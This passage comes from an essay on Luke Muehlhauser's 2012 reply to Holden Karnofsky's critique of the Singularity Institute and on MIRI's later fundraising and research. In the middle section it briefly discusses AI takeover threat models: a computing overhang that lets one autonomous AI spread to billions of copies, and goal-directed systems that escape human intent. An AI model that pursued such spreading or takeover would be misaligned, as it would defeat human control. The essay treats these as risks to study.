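Muehlhauser thought that Yudkowsky's account of an FAI team answered this objection. Part of the team's expertise would be judging which research future developments were likely to make obsolete, so it would not work blindly on one design. SI wanted experts on "the consequences of mathematical objects for things humans value", and it would need them however people built AGI, because any AGI is a mathematical object with large consequences. This makes the mission harder to render irrelevant but also vaguer, and Karnofsky responded that a broader mission demands stronger evidence of competence. Muehlhauser didn't directly answer the point about Watson and Siri.

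Many people also believed that SI's case depended on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes humanity before anyone can react. Muehlhauser found this understandable, given SI's name and Yudkowsky's long advocacy of the idea. He offered a case that does without it:

1. Machine intelligences will eventually perform most tasks. People can copy and modify them, which would make them economically dominant even without other advantages, and there is plenty of room for intelligence above the level of the human brain.
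2. They won't necessarily do things people like. Advanced intelligences may be goal-directed by nature, and even if developers build tools, these may be unsafe and businesses will have reasons to turn them into agents. Getting an autonomous AI to do exactly what someone wants is very hard.
3. People can improve the odds. Researchers can clarify the risk, learn to engineer goal-directed systems safely, find ways to limit and control AI, and work on coordination between developers.
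4. They should start now. The mathematics may take a long time, the market rewards building AI more than it rewards caution, AI may not be far away, and the transition could be fast.

A "computing overhang" is one way the transition could be fast without self-improvement. Hardware powerful enough for AI may become common long before anyone works out the software. Once someone does, a great many computers will be ready to run it, and the world could go from one autonomous AI to 10 billion as fast as the software can be copied.

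The argument needs fewer special assumptions than the scenario Karnofsky described, and several independent reasons support most of its steps. But all four steps have to be true. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. That is ample reason for concern about AI, but it is a weaker reply to Karnofsky, who already considered existential risk a promising cause and doubted only that SI's theory would help. Friendliness theory is one of several items in the third step, and Muehlhauser did not argue that it was the best of them.

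Some readers of *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* found this the most persuasive part of the essay. Others thought it incomplete. One wrote that Muehlhauser had responded to "only part" of what Karnofsky probably meant, and listed four assumptions that SI's relevance seemed to depend on:

- whether one AI takes over the world or many diverse ones limit each other's power;
- how large a team it takes to build the first AGI, since a nonprofit could not pay for thousands of people;
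- whether anyone can make a concept such as "friendly" clear enough to program;
- whether an AI with explicitly programmed goals is feasible before AIs with messier goals become dominant.

Much like Karnofsky, this commenter concluded that SI had a greater than 90 percent chance of becoming irrelevant, but considered that a very weak argument against an organization working on existential risk. This seems a better defense than Muehlhauser's. A charity with nearly a 10 percent chance of affecting human survival could be an excellent use of money, and this argument doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. It still assumes that SI's effect would be good, which Karnofsky denied.

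Another commenter accepted that significant AI risk could arise within 30 years by any of several routes, but objected that SI's remedy depended on too many conditions. It would work only if AI could improve itself exponentially, a friendly design existed, somebody could prove it friendly, SI's mathematicians found the proof, and they persuaded engineers to build the design before a rival finished. The commenter compared SI with humanitarians in 1910 preparing for the unknown dangers of theoretical physics, who could hardly have foreseen chain reactions and would have done better to try to stop the First World War. This criticism is stronger than Karnofsky's own because it casts doubt on the remedy even if Muehlhauser is right about the danger. Muehlhauser could answer that his experts would adapt to whatever happened, but the commenter did not see what a team with a general knowledge of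 the mathematics could do if, for instance, AI first arrived through the emulation of a human brain.

One commenter argued that the computing overhang makes FAI expertise less valuable. If billions of AIs spread across the world's computers, the commenter reasoned, they would vary and compete, and evolution would favor the copies that spread best. Friendliness would probably not survive this if it is as delicate as SI believed. Another reader replied that the first AI could check every copy for errors, and that identical copies would share the same goals and cooperate. The first commenter answered that people would get hold of the code and alter it, and that a future in which nobody did so would require more separate assumptions to hold.

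## The case for funding the institute, and what followed

*Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* opens with short sections that argue for funding SI in three steps, from existential risk to AI and then to SI. Muehlhauser meant these sections to keep readers who accepted everything he wrote about AI from giving their money to someone else.

### From future lives to a donation

The first step rests on Bostrom's arithmetic. He reasoned that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustainably support a billion people, at least 10¹⁸ human lives lie ahead. That figure is actually the number of years lived. If each life lasts a century, the total is 10¹⁶ lives, the figure Bostrom used a few lines later. Either number is far larger than the seven billion people alive in 2012. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should dominate the decisions of anyone who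 acts from impersonal concern for humankind. Muehlhauser said he did not have space to argue with readers who do not value future people.

Muehlhauser put AI first partly because a Friendly AI could prevent every other catastrophe, whereas preventing a disaster from synthetic biology would give people only some years or decades before the next dangerous technology. He also thought AI was probably the first existential risk people would face. He argued that some people would survive a nuclear war in bunkers, but a hostile superintelligence could seek out any survivors.

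Karnofsky was not persuaded. He objected that Muehlhauser had shown how beneficial it would be to deal with AI well, but not how likely a donor was to help bring that about. The gap is serious, because the first reason counts only if somebody can build a Friendly AI, and Muehlhauser had acknowledged that the idea might be incoherent. Muehlhauser also said he could share only "the tiniest fraction" of his evidence for the second reason.

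In the third step Muehlhauser compared SI with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI had Oxford's credibility and published many academic papers. SI was not bound by a university's caution, so it could pursue research that academics found weird and recruit people in unusual ways, such as through fan fiction. Bostrom had said much the same, and added that if one of the two were about to close, donors should probably support that one. Muehlhauser named three projects that SI was better suited to carry out if it had enough money: a scholarly wiki on AI risk with dozens of part-time contributors, unusual ways of reaching young mathematicians, and a series of articles by Yudkowsky called "Open Problems in Friendly AI". The wiki and the articles did not yet exist.

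Muehlhauser agreed that if someone launched a more effective and equally flexible organization, SI should probably fold and try to pass on its donors and best people. But he thought it easier to reform SI than to replace it. SI had already attracted attention, money and talent, along with some bad reputation, and had learned to run a charity whose mission sounds like science fiction or apocalyptic religion and for which very few researchers are qualified. One commenter, otherwise unconvinced by the essay, found this argument compelling, but pointed out that experience with a hard problem does not show that an organization is good at it. Muehlhauser answered that he had meant the argument only as a reason to improve SI instead of starting again, so it does not address the concerns of a donor who doubts that either organization would make a difference.

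### Movement-building first

Karnofsky had complained that SI spent most of its time on things other than AI research. Muehlhauser replied that until very recently SI had to focus on movement-building, the work of attracting people and money to a cause. He said an FAI team needed at least a few million dollars a year, and enough smart, altruistic people who cared about AI risk for SI to find exceptional mathematicians among them.

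Later evidence partly supports him. For its *2013 in Review* (2014), the institute, by then renamed MIRI, asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it. Of about 35 who answered, 21 had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or the blog Overcoming Bias, and four through his Harry Potter story. The writing did bring in donors, but from a small community, and MIRI still found it very difficult to win over people who had not already spent a long time with these ideas.

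A reader asked in July 2012 how donors could know that they were not "merely funding a bunch of movement-building leading to no real progress". Muehlhauser sympathized. He said he had lobbied for "Open Problems" since SI hired him, and that Yudkowsky planned to start it in mid-August. Another commenter suggested that SI publish a detailed plan for the first six months of a fully funded team and collect the money in escrow, returning it if the total fell short. Skeptics could then back the plan without first trusting SI to reach full funding. Muehlhauser called the idea promising but estimated that it would take 40 to 100 hours of work, which he could not spare. Even 100 hours seems worth spending, given that he hoped to raise millions.

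### Karnofsky's higher bar

In his response under the essay, Karnofsky distinguished three missions that SI might have: assembling a team to build a Friendly AGI, developing a theory of friendliness that other builders could use, or reducing the risks of AGI by whatever means worked, including the other two. He thought a donor could judge a narrow mission fairly easily, because the organization can say what it will deliver and when, and outsiders can criticize the result. A broad mission gives a donor less to check, so the donor needs much more confidence in the people pursuing it.

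Muehlhauser's broad description of the FAI team therefore raised the standard SI had to meet. Karnofsky considered the Sequences, the Harry Potter story and the Singularity Summit to be SI's main achievements. He had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough. He also denied that existential risk should dominate a donor's decisions. He attributed both this disagreement and his insistence on comparing SI with all other charities to deep differences in worldview.

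Commenters argued about how much proof such a charity should give its donors. One said that SI's being exceptionally good at using money to reduce existential risk was an extraordinary claim. Yudkowsky warned against confusing large consequences with improbability. Global warming, he said, has enormous consequences, but standard physics predicts it. The commenter replied that the claim was improbable simply because it is false of most charities.

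Another commenter compared SI with a charity that prevents heart attacks. If the charity's patients have a 10 percent chance of a heart attack over ten years and only 5 percent have one, the treatment probably works. If 12 percent do, the charity should try something else. But if the ten-year risk from AI is 1 percent and spending $5 million on brilliant mathematicians cuts it to 0.8 percent, nobody could observe the difference. A donor would then have little to judge except the people doing the work.

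The same invented numbers are useful for thinking about Pascal's Mugging. With them, a $1,000 gift has about one chance in 2.5 million of averting a catastrophe, while the whole project has one chance in 500. Muehlhauser's denial that SI relied on tiny probabilities is reasonable if it refers to the project, since any one donor's share of a large effort is small. But he did not estimate SI's chances, so readers could not tell whether they were closer to one in 500 or one in a billion.

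Other readers asked whether anyone should fund this work yet. One argued that a hundred years earlier would have been too soon, and that the first organizations to tackle a problem tend to appear before they can do any good. Another answered that much of the mathematics and philosophy does not depend on current technology, and that it would have been better to start 300 years ago. Yudkowsky granted that researchers a century earlier would have struggled to recognize the problem. He told the first reader that anyone unconvinced by his writings should probably fund the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) instead.

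### Waiting with a donor-advised fund

Muehlhauser objected to Karnofsky's suggestion that donors put their money in a donor-advised fund. He asked which public charity would run it, and noted that the charity would have no legal duty to follow the donor's wishes. Karnofsky replied that opening an account with Vanguard, Schwab or Fidelity was simple, that he doubted any of them would refuse a grant to a group like SI, and that anyone could test this. Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed that these firms were unlikely to overrule their clients.

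Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organization impressive enough for the broadest of the three missions, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if many of SI's donors withheld their money. Muehlhauser wanted to hear the answer too. Dai's objection was better than either of Muehlhauser's own, because if no such organization is likely to appear, withholding money only postpones the work, unless the loss of income pushes SI itself to improve.

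### How readers took it

One reader wrote that the essay made a strong case for further donations and gave $3,000. Another agreed and gave $1,100. The commenter who proposed the escrow fund summarized the case less favorably, saying that nobody else is better suited to the work, that SI attracts smart people, and that it needs more money before it can make real progress on its main task. Another reader thought less of SI after one bad argument in Yudkowsky's post on tools.

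Muehlhauser suspected that detailed answers might cost SI money. He reasoned that people mostly give because they feel warmly toward a charity, and that every additional statement gives them something else to disagree with. One donor's comment under Muehlhauser's *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012) is mild evidence against this. The donor, who had just given twice the usual amount, praised the attitude SI had shown in responding to Karnofsky.

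The clearest testimony is in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), in which an anonymous donor names Karnofsky's critique as one of the biggest reasons for trusting the institute. The donor had thought several of his objections were plainly mistaken, then found that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky rejected them on similar grounds. The donor concluded that few people understood the problem and that these two did, and donated after four months of thought. This is one person's account, and MIRI chose to publish it. The reasoning is also risky, as the donor recognized, because someone who takes intelligent disagreement as evidence that few people understand the problem can become more confident with every critic.

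### Money, and the turn to mathematics

SI had opened a fundraising drive a week before the essay appeared. According to MIRI's *Summer Challenge* (2012), Jaan Tallinn and three other donors would match up to $150,000 in gifts. SI had raised $70,000 when Muehlhauser advertised the drive on LessWrong in the second half of July. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that the drive had reached its target on 29 July. With matching, it brought in $300,000. The essay, the advertisement and the deadline may each have helped.

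On 16 July, Muehlhauser's *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012) compared SI's position with the plan it had adopted a year earlier. It reported success on publications, donor relations and the launch of CFAR, but little progress on estimating the risk from AI. He judged SI "a bit behind" where he had hoped it would be. A donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge, and supporters were impatient for research. He thought SI could not complete its recovery unless fundraising improved within three to six months.

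He also published a timetable. Before January 2013, SI would finish launching CFAR, reduce the time its core staff spent on the Summit, and publish "Open Problems". It would pay one or two researchers to write up the technical ideas, then use the results to interest mathematicians from about April 2013. From about September, visible research would attract more money and let SI hire more researchers.

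SI went further with the Summit than Muehlhauser had planned. In December 2012 it sold the conference, along with the Singularity Institute brand and web address, to Singularity University, a separate organization that runs courses on new technology (Singularity University, 2012). The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), in which Muehlhauser declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", said that most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for an FAI team. The winter drive sought $115,000 in gifts for donors to match. SI extended the deadline from 5 to 20 January (*2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute*, 2012), and MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) put the total at $230,000. Ten days after the extended deadline, the organization became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that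 the sale required a new name and that researchers had felt awkward about working under a narrow or "partisan" one.

In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It doubted that more outreach was worth much, and more prestigious groups at Oxford and Cambridge could now do it. Good strategic research was hard to buy because few people knew enough to contribute, but a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk. When MIRI posted a draft result, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

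MIRI did not mention Karnofsky among its reasons for the change, and Muehlhauser had wanted more research since becoming director. But the change answered part of Karnofsky's complaint, because mathematicians can check a proof much more easily than a donor can check whether a movement is useful. It fitted poorly with Muehlhauser's picture of experts on every kind of AI risk, because strategic research, which compares the possible approaches, now received a minority of the research budget. Most of the effort went to the kind of theory that Karnofsky thought would probably be irrelevant.

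MIRI's fundraising improved. Between March 2013 and February 2014, it raised about $1.66 million, including gifts in kind, and it estimated its growth over the previous year at about 75 percent. Three donors gave more than half of the money: Jed McCaleb ($525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP), Peter Thiel ($250,000) and Tallinn ($100,000). Thiel's gift equaled the limit he had set for matching other donors in *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013). Such large gifts are some evidence of the endorsement Karnofsky had found missing, though not of agreement on details.

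By spring 2014 MIRI had three full-time Friendly AI researchers. It had started the team on well under the "few million dollars a year" that Muehlhauser had called necessary, so either he had overestimated the cost or he had a larger team in mind. MIRI set a goal of $1.7 million for the following year. Its *2014 review* (2015) gives $1,237,557 for calendar year 2014, along with 14 technical papers or reports.

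### What became of the promises

Muehlhauser had relied most on the promise of a series called "Open Problems in Friendly AI". It was due to appear in late August 2012, and in late September a reader asked where it was. By December Yudkowsky had published 12 posts of a different series, on the theory of knowledge, which MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) called the precursor to "Open Problems". In April 2013 he was drafting an account of one problem, the Löbian obstacle, which concerns how a system that relies on proofs can trust a modified version of itself. A year later MIRI reported that several more problems had written descriptions, so researchers did get something to work on, though it came late and in pieces.

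Workshops served much of the purpose Muehlhauser had intended for the articles. In November 2012, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two others spent a week on one problem. They found a way for a logic to assign probabilities to its own statements that partly avoids a classic limit on what formal systems can express about truth. The participants thought the result was enough for one to three papers. MIRI planned more workshops at about $5,000 each, which let it test people and methods before hiring anyone.

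SI never built the scholarly wiki in the form described in July. Instead, it updated more than 120 pages of the existing LessWrong wiki, including one on tool AI. The paper on timeless decision theory was also unfinished at the end of the year, when SI's plans still included a short technical introduction to the theory.

Muehlhauser wrote in July that SI had already met his promise about peer-reviewed publications, and in December SI counted 11 new research publications of all kinds. One paper, written with an FHI researcher, found that experts predict AI no better than other people and that predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead. But according to a note now attached to the newsletter that announced the paper, these findings rest on an error in the data.

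By early 2015 MIRI had switched to accrual accounting, which records income and costs when they arise instead of when cash changes hands. This improved its bookkeeping but wasn't the audit that some readers had wanted in 2012. Steven Kaas's post on Pascal's Mugging was still in development when Muehlhauser mentioned it again in the comments, and SI's December list of notable articles does not include it. Karnofsky had also wanted a clear measure of success, but Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013) that the institute had no numerical measures that tracked reasonably well what it cared about.

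### Karnofsky's later views

Karnofsky kept talking with the people he had criticized. He discussed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in October 2013, and existential risk more broadly in January 2014. In 2015 Muehlhauser left MIRI to work for GiveWell.

In a 2016 essay, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky wrote that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He had once guessed that experts who ignored the danger had good reasons, and that the distinction between tools and agents might be one of them. He changed his view as he got to know AI researchers and saw how they reacted to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

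He was slower to change his mind about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell Labs, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its technical work. In 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because a leading machine-learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's results very favorably. By July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million in total, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

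MIRI has since resumed the outreach it reduced in 2013. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.
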